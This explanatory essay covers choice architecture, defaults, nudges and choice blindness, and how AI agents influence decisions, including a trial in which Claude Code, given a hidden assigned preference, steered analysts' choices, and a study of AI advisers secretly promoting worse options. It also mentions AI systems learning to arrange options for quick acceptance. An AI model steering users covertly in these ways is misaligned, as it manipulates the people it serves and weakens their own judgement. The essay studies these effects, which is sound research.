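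Weak preferences probably explain more. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice, and they cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. Someone who barely preferred one face may look again, decide that the other is just as good, and so change her mind, perhaps knowingly. Wu's comparisons were often close too, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But weak preferences can't easily explain why people missed nearly a third of the reversals of their most extreme moral ratings.

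### The right face after the wrong movement

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, reversed the usual experiment to see whether people would reject something they had chosen. Eighty people looked at pairs of faces, which the computer then covered with images of playing cards. They moved a cursor to the card that hid the face they preferred, and the computer showed them a face. They could accept it or press a button to say they preferred the other one.

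When the cursor moved normally but the computer swapped the faces, people accepted the wrong face 77% of the time. When the computer forced the cursor to the wrong card and showed the wrong face, they accepted it only 27% of the time. When the computer forced the cursor to the wrong card but also swapped the faces, people saw the face they had wanted, yet they rejected it 59% of the time and were very confident that they preferred the other one.

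People seem to have relied more on how the movement went than on what they got. This shortcut is reasonable in daily life, where reaching for the wrong thing usually means getting it. But the finding is a problem for the comparator model, which predicts that people will accept an outcome that matches their intention. It also suggests that the official could feel reassured about a plan she didn't want if she clicked "approve" smoothly, or doubt a plan she did want if the mouse slipped.

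When people chose between the same faces again, they were less likely to choose the one they had wrongly rejected. But after an ordinary swap with a normal cursor movement, their later choices did not change significantly, so choice blindness may not reliably change preferences.

### What a swap can and cannot show

In all these swaps, the researchers intervened after people had chosen. A woman who chose the blonde and later praised dark hair had still made her own choice. The mismatch shows that her explanation, however sincere, is poor evidence of which face she chose and why. Choice blindness therefore doesn't directly support the claim that whoever makes the options makes the decision.

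It does affect what an investigator can learn by questioning the official. Suppose the system records plan C by mistake and asks her to write a justification for the file. She might produce a good one, and readers of the file would think she had weighed the plans and settled on the ferry. Even if she had really signed C, the same justification would not prove that the ferry's merits had persuaded her. The same caution applies when experts repeat an AI agent's arguments as their own reasons, since they may have found the arguments convincing or merely convenient.

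The stocking experiment is a closer parallel to choosing from an AI-generated menu, because the position of the stockings influenced people before they chose. Nisbett and Wilson discovered that influence by counting which pairs people selected, and could not have discovered it from anyone's explanation.

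## How far defaults, order and shortlists move choices

Nisbett and Wilson's method of counting what people select can also measure the effect of other features of a menu. These features, which researchers call choice architecture, include the number of options, their order and wording, and the default (the option that takes effect if the person does nothing). In 2008 Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler popularised the word "nudge" for a change in choice architecture that steers people without forbidding any option or significantly changing what it costs. If a nudge changes what many people choose, whoever arranges the menu has some control over the result, even though every option is still available.

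### Organ donors who did nothing

The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared European countries with opt-in systems, where people become donors only if they register, and opt-out systems, where everyone is a donor unless they decline. In the opt-in countries, 4% to 28% of people counted as consenting, compared with 86% to nearly 100% in the opt-out countries. Their chart of these results often features in teaching about defaults, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

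These percentages are the share of people whom the law treats as willing to donate their organs. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that the psychologist Dan Ariely described them as the share who are willing. Someone who has never heard of the register counts as consenting in Austria but not in Germany.

The chart is also a poor guide to the number of transplants, because families may object and hospitals may lack the staff or equipment. After allowing for religion, education and medical infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 actual donors per million people in opt-out countries and 14.1 in opt-in countries. The opt-out figure is about 16% higher, a far smaller gap than the one in consent. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in health care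 infrastructure.

Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment, which is better evidence about causes. They asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed donors, and when they had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. So the opt-out default gave nearly the same result as asking people, while the opt-in default left out many who would have agreed if asked.

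### Why people stay with a default

Researchers usually give three explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

The first explanation for why people keep defaults is effort, since keeping one takes no action and little thought. In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021), defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial one or none when they had longer. This suggests that people use defaults to save themselves thinking, although people in a hurry may also rely more on what they take to be advice. Physical effort could matter too. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement. Effort can't explain everything, though, because the default still had an effect in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment,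 where changing the answer took one click.

People may also read a default as a recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

Finally, a default can become the reference point against which people judge the other options. Giving it up then feels like a loss, and people tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains. Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) found that arbitrarily labelling a policy option the "status quo" made it more attractive.

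Suppose the transport official's software opens with plan B already ticked. She may leave the tick because changing it means filling in another form, because she takes it as advice, or because choosing the ferry now feels like giving up the shuttles. How much control she has depends on the reason. She can discount advice when she distrusts the system, but if she leaves the tick to avoid a form, her opinion of ferries may have no effect.

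Strictly, a default is what happens if she does nothing, so a ticked box is not a default if nothing happens until she signs. An AI agent sets a true default when it tells her it will book the shuttles at five o'clock unless she objects. If she is in a meeting and doesn't reply, the booking goes ahead.

### The dispute over size

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results on defaults, covering nearly 74,000 people. The average effect, measured by Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary), was 0.68, which puts the average person in one group above about three-quarters of the other. In yes-or-no decisions, people chose an option 27 percentage points more often when it was the default. If nobody reacted against the default, 27 people in 100 got whichever outcome was preselected, and the other 73 would have got the same outcome either way.

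The results varied widely, however. Forty-six of the 58 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of nudges of all kinds. The average effect size was 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and the figure for defaults was 0.62. These averages may be too high, because small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones. A small study reaches statistical significance only if its effect looks large, and researchers and journals tend not to publish studies that fall short of significance.

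In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data. They combined several statistical models of how studies go unpublished and gave the most weight to those that predicted the data best. They also repeated the analysis using only the most precise result from each study, because many studies had reported more than one.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise results only |
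|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Changing how options are arranged, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Changing the information people get | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Helping people do what they intend, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of the reanalysis overstates its results. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for information and reminders, but called the evidence on arrangement undecided, with a range from zero to 0.43. They also noted that some nudges may work even where the average effect is close to zero.

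Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) expands on that last point. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an estimated centre near zero implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Even in Maier and colleagues' model, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

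Replication Index also shows that such an average can include odd results. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days. Customers ate more on those days, but the figure is so high mainly because so many of them finished their food that the amounts eaten hardly varied. It is also debatable whether a bigger portion is a nudge.

### Government trials, and what they left out

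DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies. In 126 trials covering more than 23 million people, the average nudge increased the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic papers, the average increase was 8.7 points.

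The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result had only about a one-in-ten chance of publication. Allowing for this reduces the academic average to 3.2 points. Academics also dealt with people face to face more often, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

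We can learn little about defaults from this, because DellaVigna and Linos left them out. Only one of the units' trials had changed a default, and institutional constraints largely prevented the units from trying more. The exclusion covered only defaults in the strict sense. A letter that gives someone a "default" appointment for a flu jab did not count as one, because a person who ignores it stays unvaccinated.

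That example helps explain why defaults hold up better than most nudges. A reminder works only if people open it, understand it and act on it, while a default also works on people who never notice it. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), the effect of home energy reports fades by 10% to 20% a year once the reports stop, but a one-off change to a default needs no repetition. Even Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, make an exception for defaults.

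The statistical case is less secure than this agreement suggests. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies of defaults, and their method implied that these had found larger effects, which would raise the average to 0.80. But they warn that such tests can mislead when results vary this much. *Emotion Beyond Bias* also describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which arranging options differently had an average effect of 0.40 and providing information 0.23, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Defaults seem to matter a good deal in many cases, but it isn't safe to apply the 27 points to any particular menu.

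### What people feel when a default steers them

People follow a nudge slightly more often when it is explained to them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications that compared a nudge with the same nudge plus an explanation, and found an average difference of 0.12 in favour of the explained version. This result goes against the philosopher Luc Bovens's 2009 suggestion that nudges "work best in the dark", which implies that telling people about a default would weaken its effect.

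That small advantage may not be real. Some corrections for publication bias removed it, though another made it larger, and it disappeared when Bruns and colleagues compared each kind of nudge with no nudge. Some of the explanations also asked people to help the researchers, which is itself a reason to comply. All but two of the 117 results came from laboratory or online studies. But 103 concerned defaults, so there is fair evidence that disclosing a default doesn't weaken it much, at least for small decisions made online.

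People also seem to feel no less free when a default steers them. In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) asked online participants to take a version of a questionnaire that was five minutes longer, for no extra pay. For some, the longer version was already selected. Participants then rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself", which comes close to measuring whether they felt they had made the choice themselves.

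In the first study, 451 people only imagined being asked. Those who saw the preselected answer expected to feel slightly less autonomous (3.80 versus 3.96 on a five-point scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second study, 454 people made the choice for real. The default led more people to take the longer version, yet those who saw the default reported as much autonomy as those who did not. A third study, with 1,322 people, tested both imagined and real choices and explained the default to some of those who saw it. People who imagined the choice expected a default to reduce their autonomy if they had read the explanation, but people who actually faced the default reported no loss, with or without the explanation.

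The default changed what people did without changing how much they felt the choice was theirs. This is some evidence against the prediction, drawn from the experiment in which people read "left" or "right" before pressing a key, that openly labelled influence makes people feel less that a decision is their own. Perhaps five minutes of someone's time is too little to care about, or a preselected answer is so familiar that people don't regard it as interference. A company that surveyed its users about their sense of autonomy would not have found the default's influence.

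### When a chatbot comments on the menu

An AI system can set a default like any other software, but it can also discuss the options with the person choosing. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), originally the British government's nudge unit, tested how such advice affects some well-known biases. In August 2025, BIT gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of hypothetical decisions. One group had no help, a second could consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth had to consult a version that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

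In three of the decisions, people who had to consult the ordinary chatbot were much less affected by irrelevant facts.

| Irrelevant fact | What BIT measured | No chatbot | Had to consult it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having already paid $300 for a meeting room, instead of $30 | Extra people who kept the room when a better one was free | 29 points | 16 points |
| Bad luck on the more reliable route to an airport | Extra people who switched to the less reliable route | 32 points | 10 points |
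| A random number, either 100 or 50,000 | Change in the median guess at daily births in the US | 24,000 | 2,000 |

The fourth decision had the opposite result. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a more expensive bundle that included the print edition. Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the bundle. Nobody has much reason to buy the decoy, but earlier research had found that it makes the bundle look like a bargain. The decoy did not increase sales of the bundle among people without the chatbot, but it had a larger effect among those who had to consult the chatbot.

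BIT's own tests of the chatbot suggest why. With the decoy on the list, the chatbot correctly warned that the decoy was there to push people towards the bundle. It then recommended the bundle as the most logical choice on a direct comparison, which is the comparison the decoy is meant to prompt. Without the decoy, it sometimes described the bundle's price as a trick and steered people to the cheaper subscription. The advice therefore depended on which options were listed, and people who followed it were influenced more by the list than they would have been alone. An official who asks a second AI system to check the first one's shortlist could have the same problem.

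Uneven dropout is a large caveat to these results. Using the chatbot took time, and only 70% of the people who had to consult the ordinary version finished the survey, compared with 94% of those without it. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. The benefits also didn't last. When BIT took the chatbot away and gave everyone new decisions with a decoy or a sunk cost, the groups did not differ significantly.

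### Trying many menus

BIT wrote the menus and the chatbot only commented on them. When the AI system also arranges the options, the average effect of a nudge may be a poor guide to its influence, because the system can choose a nudge that works better than average. DellaVigna and Linos make a similar point about government units, which can test several letters and send the best one. This is one reason they regard 1.4 points as a likely lower bound.

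Replication Index reports that in the model used by Maier and colleagues, true effects vary around their average of 0.04 with a standard deviation of about 0.3. As a rough calculation, if a system tried ten arrangements drawn at random from that distribution and could measure each one exactly, the best would have an effect of about 0.5, slightly more than the average of 0.43 before the correction. Ten layouts of one bus menu would probably differ less than ten studies of different behaviours, so the real gain could be much smaller. But a system that personalises its shortlists can look for the best arrangement for each person separately.

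If developers reward an AI system when users accept a suggestion quickly, it may learn to use whichever order and wording produce quick acceptance, even without intending to influence users' choices.

### Hiding an option and playing it down

The official's system could make her less likely to choose the summer closure by putting it last, in a dull paragraph, or by leaving it out. These two methods limit her control in different ways.

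Presentation most influences people who have little reason to prefer one option, like the passers-by who compared identical stockings. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which how strongly a nudge affected people depended on whether they already wanted the option it favoured. An official who strongly favours closing the bridge in summer will probably find that plan in the dull paragraph and sign it anyway, while one who barely cares may take whichever plan comes first. Firm views therefore offer real protection, although a system can weaken it by describing very different plans in nearly the same words.

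Leaving an option out affects even people who would have strongly preferred it. Suppose 40 officials in 100 would choose the summer closure if they saw it. Moving it to the bottom of the list might lose the ten who only slightly prefer it, but removing it loses all 40, except any who think of it themselves or ask for more options. Likewise, the official in the agenda-setting model wanted four buses but took seven because nobody showed her four.

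An experiment that only reordered plans A, B and C would miss the effect of leaving out the summer plan. Officials might choose the same plan in every order, and researchers might conclude that the officials were firmly in control. To separate the effects of order and omission, researchers could show one group all four plans with the summer plan first, a second group all four with the summer plan last, a third group only A, B and C, and a fourth group all four in random order. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of order, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of omission.

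The decoy shows that the two effects can also combine. Adding a print-only subscription can change which of the other two people prefer, even though those two stay the same. Removing an option can do the reverse. If one of the 17 missing drafts was a shuttle plan that cost as much as B and ran less often, the official would never have signed it, but seeing it might have made B look like better value than the ferry. The filter could therefore change her choice even if it removed nothing she wanted.

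## A trial of experts whose AI agent was secretly given a preference

Most of the experiments on defaults involved small decisions by non-experts. Experts might be harder to steer, since they know what to look for and have a professional reputation to protect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). Fifty professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, without knowing that a coin flip had determined which side the agent would take on each important decision.

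### A farm programme and an undefined goal

The analysts advised Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the members had signed up. The board would extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and would otherwise consider ending it, but the board had not defined productivity.

Members had chosen whether to sign up, so the enrolled farms may have been more productive from the start. Causal inference is the branch of statistics used to separate a programme's effects from differences like these. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that all the analysts had passed a test in causal inference and that 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But they were new to farming. According to the German technology site KIberblick's *Fachleute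 folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), just under a third had at most two years' experience of analytical work.

Each analyst had to make four decisions to reach an estimate. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the researchers' diagram of the options.

Analysts had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, which also reflects what the farm spent. They also had to decide whether the estimate should cover only the enrolled farms or the whole membership, including farms that might benefit less, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

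The remaining decision was how to compare farms. Suppose output rose from 100 units to 108 on enrolled farms after the service began, and from 90 to 95 on the others. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the second increase from the first, which gives an estimated effect of three units. The alternative takes the 13-unit gap between the later figures and subtracts the part explained by the farms' size, soil and other characteristics.

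A competent analyst could defend either option in each case, but 新智元 reports that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

### Which way the agent leaned

The researchers flipped a virtual coin to set the agent's preference for each analyst and each decision. One analyst's agent might favour yield per hectare and equal weights, while another's might favour the opposite choices. Hidden instructions required the agent to treat the preference as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and argue for it as strongly as the data allowed. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. KIberblick reports that none of the analysts suspected that the agent had been assigned a preference.

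Herdagdelen and colleagues found that analysts' choices matched the agent's lean 86% of the time. Because the leans were random, the match rate would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. 新智元 gives the match rate for each decision.

| Decision | Options | Share who went with the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
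| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences, or adjusted levels | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

The flip rate, meaning the difference in how often analysts chose an option when the agent leaned towards it and when it leaned away, was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, so early results could in principle have influenced it, but that could hardly explain an effect this large. Because the flip rate compares two opposite pushes, the average effect of one push would be half as large, or 36 points, compared with an agent that argued for neither option.

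KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If the agent had already written code for the option it favoured, that option was also the default.

In 38 cases, an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before using Claude Code. The agent wrote the code, then argued for the other option on two of the decisions, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

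Some of these earlier views may have been tentative, and 38 cases is a small number. But it seems unlikely that the agent influenced only analysts who had no opinion to begin with.

### From four choices to one recommendation

A fifth coin flip set the agent's lean on the final recommendation, where its influence was smaller and less certain. When the agent leaned towards extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it leaned towards ending it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). They also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that went against their own estimate, and estimated the effect at 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110). These results don't rule out an effect. Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation,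 so the trial was much less able to detect an effect on the recommendation.

The effect was probably smaller because little remained to be decided by then. An analyst whose estimate was 6% would recommend extending the service, and one whose estimate was 1% would not, regardless of the agent's output. Analysts could also suggest a one-year pilot, so those near the threshold could avoid choosing between the two.

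The agent had already influenced the estimate through the four earlier decisions. Among analysts who recommended extending or ending the service, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the four leans alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis. Four coin flips also have 16 possible combinations, so with at most 50 recommendations the prediction could partly reflect chance. Still, one would expect this result if each choice moved the estimate by several points and the board's threshold then determined the recommendation.

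Someone who studied only the analysts' final recommendations would therefore underestimate the agent's influence. The analysts were fairly free to recommend what they liked, just as the transport official was free to choose from the bus company's menu. But most recommended what their numbers supported, and those numbers depended on choices the agent had largely settled. Turner points out that an analysis can look sound, and have correct code and calculations, while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered.

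### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without access to the conversation. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, unlike many people in the choice blindness experiments. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

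新智元 reports that 52% of analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely theirs.

The analysts' confidence in the recommendation did not indicate how much the agent had influenced them. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (would stake their professional reputation on it), those who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73.

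These answers don't fully support KIberblick's headline that experts follow the agent without noticing. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people seldom name their sources when they give reasons. A doctor explaining why she prescribed a drug describes what it does, not the lecture where she learned about it. An analyst could know that the agent had suggested difference-in-differences and still answer by listing the method's advantages.

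Repeating an argument isn't necessarily confabulation either, since an argument that persuaded someone is a real reason for their choice. But the explanations leave out something important. If the coin had landed the other way, many of the analysts would probably have chosen the other option and given the other set of arguments for it. They couldn't easily have known this, because each had only one conversation.

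### Experts who denied being influenced

Some earlier research did ask experts directly whether they had been influenced. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, yet the prices affected their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this influence, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

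Psychologists call this anchoring, when a first number or proposal pulls later judgements towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. The effect can occur even when the anchor is uninformative. Requarth also cites German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence and then chose sentences closer to the number they rolled.

Unlike a dice roll, an AI agent's argument gives the expert something to assess. An asking price is somewhere in between, because sellers usually know something about what their homes are worth. The estate agents were therefore not foolish to be influenced by it. Their mistaken belief that they hadn't been is the better parallel to the trial.

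Experts have some protection against bad suggestions. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) observed 20 professionals using the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less.

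In the Greenfields trial, by contrast, expertise made little apparent difference. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, how far analysts followed the agent did not reliably depend on their research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The two findings are compatible in any case, because an expert who checks for invalid work will find nothing wrong with either of two valid options. Requarth makes a similar distinction between noticing that a suggestion is wrong and noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted.

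Knowing about AI may not help much either. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. In another experiment, people wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions even when researchers had warned them beforehand, and most didn't notice.

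### Persuaded, picking or going along

Following the agent could have been entirely reasonable, because it argued honestly for a defensible method and the analysts had no strong reason to prefer the alternative. Someone who changes their mind because of a good argument is responding to reasons, as Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control requires. On this reading, the analysts could still have rejected a bad argument, but the agent never gave them one.

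The same kind of argument could persuade analysts to choose either option, so which case they heard often mattered more than the merits of the two options. A jury that heard only one side might reach its verdict carefully and on excellent arguments, but nobody would think the evidence had settled the case. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask.

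The analysts may also have been picking, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, because the reasons on each side seemed evenly balanced. Picking can be legitimate, but some of these ties were for the cooperative's board to break. Whether productivity means output per hectare or output for the money spent depends on what the cooperative cares about, so an analyst who noticed the tie could have calculated both and let the board decide. An analyst who took the agent's suggestion let the agent decide part of the board's goal.

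Others may have gone along without being convinced. They were analysing synthetic data for a cooperative that didn't exist, so no farmer would lose money if they gave way. They were also working in an unfamiliar field, whereas an agronomist advising a real cooperative might have insisted on a particular measure of yield. The trial can't distinguish the analysts the agent persuaded from those who merely went along, and Herdagdelen and colleagues don't claim that it can. In either case, the analyst's own judgement didn't determine which method they used.

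The agent may also have been unusually persuasive, because the researchers had instructed it to take a side and argue for it. An ordinary agent might mention both options or choose one without comment. But an agent that chose silently would give the analyst less to object to, so it isn't obvious whether it would have more or less influence than one that argued.

The trial also did not test what happens when the agent favours a worse option. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this with 233 people who were not selected for expertise, as Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes. People considered decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to a fight with a friend, each with four options, one of them designed to be the best. AI advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option increased people's preference for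 it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of people called the two misleading advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. People do not reliably reject an AI system's bad advice, though Iqbal's results suggest that experts may do better.

### What the agent did for the analysts

The agent also seems to have prevented mistakes. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI, and reviewers graded everyone's work without knowing who had used the agent. They found serious errors of method or coding in six of the 11 unaided analyses and in three of the 50 done with Claude Code. The median analyst took 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

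The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Analysts who turned down an AI agent may have been less practised with modern tools, or may have worked differently in general. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Still, the gap in errors is large, and an agent that writes good code would plausibly reduce coding errors.

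It also suggests that working without AI does not always preserve control. An analyst may carefully choose to weight farms by production, but if their code contains a serious mistake, the resulting number may have little to do with that choice. An analyst who knows exactly which four options they want has a better chance of getting the estimate those options imply by using the agent. The agent can therefore give more control to people who come with firm views, while taking much of it from people who leave the choices open.

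### When every agent leans the same way

Because the leans were random, they pushed the 50 analysts about as often in one direction as in the other. This had one advantage for Greenfields, since someone who read all 50 reports would have seen how much the answer depended on the method. Ordinary agents don't vary in this way. KIberblick reports that, without an assigned lean, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If each choice had been a coin flip, any given set of five would have come up about 3% of the time.

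Suppose the transport official commissions three analyses of her shuttle plan so that she doesn't have to rely on one. All three analysts use the same agent, and all three conclude that the shuttles will work. On the judgement calls, she may have little more than one opinion, though she would naturally count three. Ten more analyses with the same agent would hardly help.

Analysts who share a textbook or a statistics package also share habits. A consistent agent could be an improvement if it always chose the better method. But at Greenfields the researchers had chosen decisions on which both sides were defensible, so the agent's consistency can't be due to the other options being wrong.

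Disagreement between human analysts can be useful for the same reason. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A later analysis of that project found that researchers' beliefs about immigration had influenced which methods they chose, which in turn affected their estimates. In the 2026 paper, adding an anti-immigration view to the prompt moved the average estimate of each of two AI coding agents only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

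Few people want a statistical result to depend on the analyst's politics, so this stability is appealing. But it could also hide how uncertain the result is. When human teams disagree, readers can see that the data allow more than one answer. If every team's agent makes the same choices, the estimates may agree even though the data would support different estimates equally well.

An agent's preferences could affect a very large number of people, and no single user would see a pattern because each would see only the suggestions made to them. Programming agents also now do more than write code. In Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code, the share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled over seven months, to about 20%.

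According to IT之家, the researchers warn that shared preferences could create a false consensus and make reviews of AI safety less independent. A company and its outside reviewers might both use the same model to decide how to measure that model's safety. If they agreed, it could be because both had accepted the same suggestions about what to measure.

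## How much credit people claim for work made with AI suggestions

About half of the analysts in the Greenfields trial regarded their recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although coin flips had decided what the agent argued for. But people who work with AI don't always take too much credit. In studies of writing, they often feel that AI-written text hardly belongs to them.

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. One is whether people feel that the work is their own, another is whether they tell others that it is, and a third is whether they know how AI influenced it. A politician who reads out a speechwriter's words claims them in public without feeling that she wrote them. A columnist who has forgotten where she read an argument may feel that it is hers.

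We also need a standard for judging whether someone claims too much credit, and the obvious one is effective control, meaning how much the person's judgement influenced the result. A person overclaims if she takes more credit than that influence supports, and underclaims if she takes less. Most studies of ownership don't measure this influence, but in a few the researchers set it themselves.

### Postcards from New York

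In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people produce four postcards each, as if they were visiting New York, and post them on a blog-style website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, supplied the text for the other three. Participants could change up to 30 words in one of these, chose another from three finished versions, and were given the last without any choices or edits.

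Afterwards, people marked a point on a line between "me" and "AI" to show whom each text should belong to. They mostly assigned the AI's postcards to the AI, and whether they had edited the text, chosen it or just received it made no significant difference. Answers also didn't differ detectably between the half who had used a version of GPT-3 trained on their own writing and the half who only believed they had.

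People also rated who had controlled the content. They felt more in control when they could edit, but choosing from three postcards did not make them feel more in control than receiving one. This seems to conflict with the experiment in which people felt more agency when they had more alternatives, but the wording of the question may explain why. Draxler and colleagues asked about control over the content, and someone who picks one of three postcards decides which one goes on the website but has no part in making any of them. Jason Allen's case raised the same distinction between deciding and making. With 30 people, the study could also have missed a small difference.

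The website had a blank field for the author's name. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI, and nearly all the others gave just their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, in which people don't feel they own the text but don't credit the AI either.

Whether this counts as overclaiming is debatable. The name on a postcard usually identifies the sender, and people don't assume the sender of a birthday card wrote the printed verse. Seventeen of the 30 thought labelling AI-assisted text should not be compulsory, and one described the AI as "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say".

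In a second experiment, 96 people received a finished postcard and chose its author or authors from a list that included "AI", "GPT-3" and their own name. This time, 71 credited the AI. The second experiment took place five months later with different people, so the comparison with the blank field isn't controlled. Still, offering a list probably made a large difference. Many people in the first experiment may have left out the AI simply because they don't think of software as an author.

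The same 96 people also posted a text they believed was written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 of them credited a human ghostwriter. Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the human significantly more often than the AI, but their test statistic is larger than these counts allow, so the gap could be due to chance. In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) cite a similar finding by He and colleagues, that people consistently gave AI less credit than human collaborators.

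How strongly people felt that the text belonged to the AI only weakly predicted whether they named the AI as an author. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other.

### Leading the work and approving it

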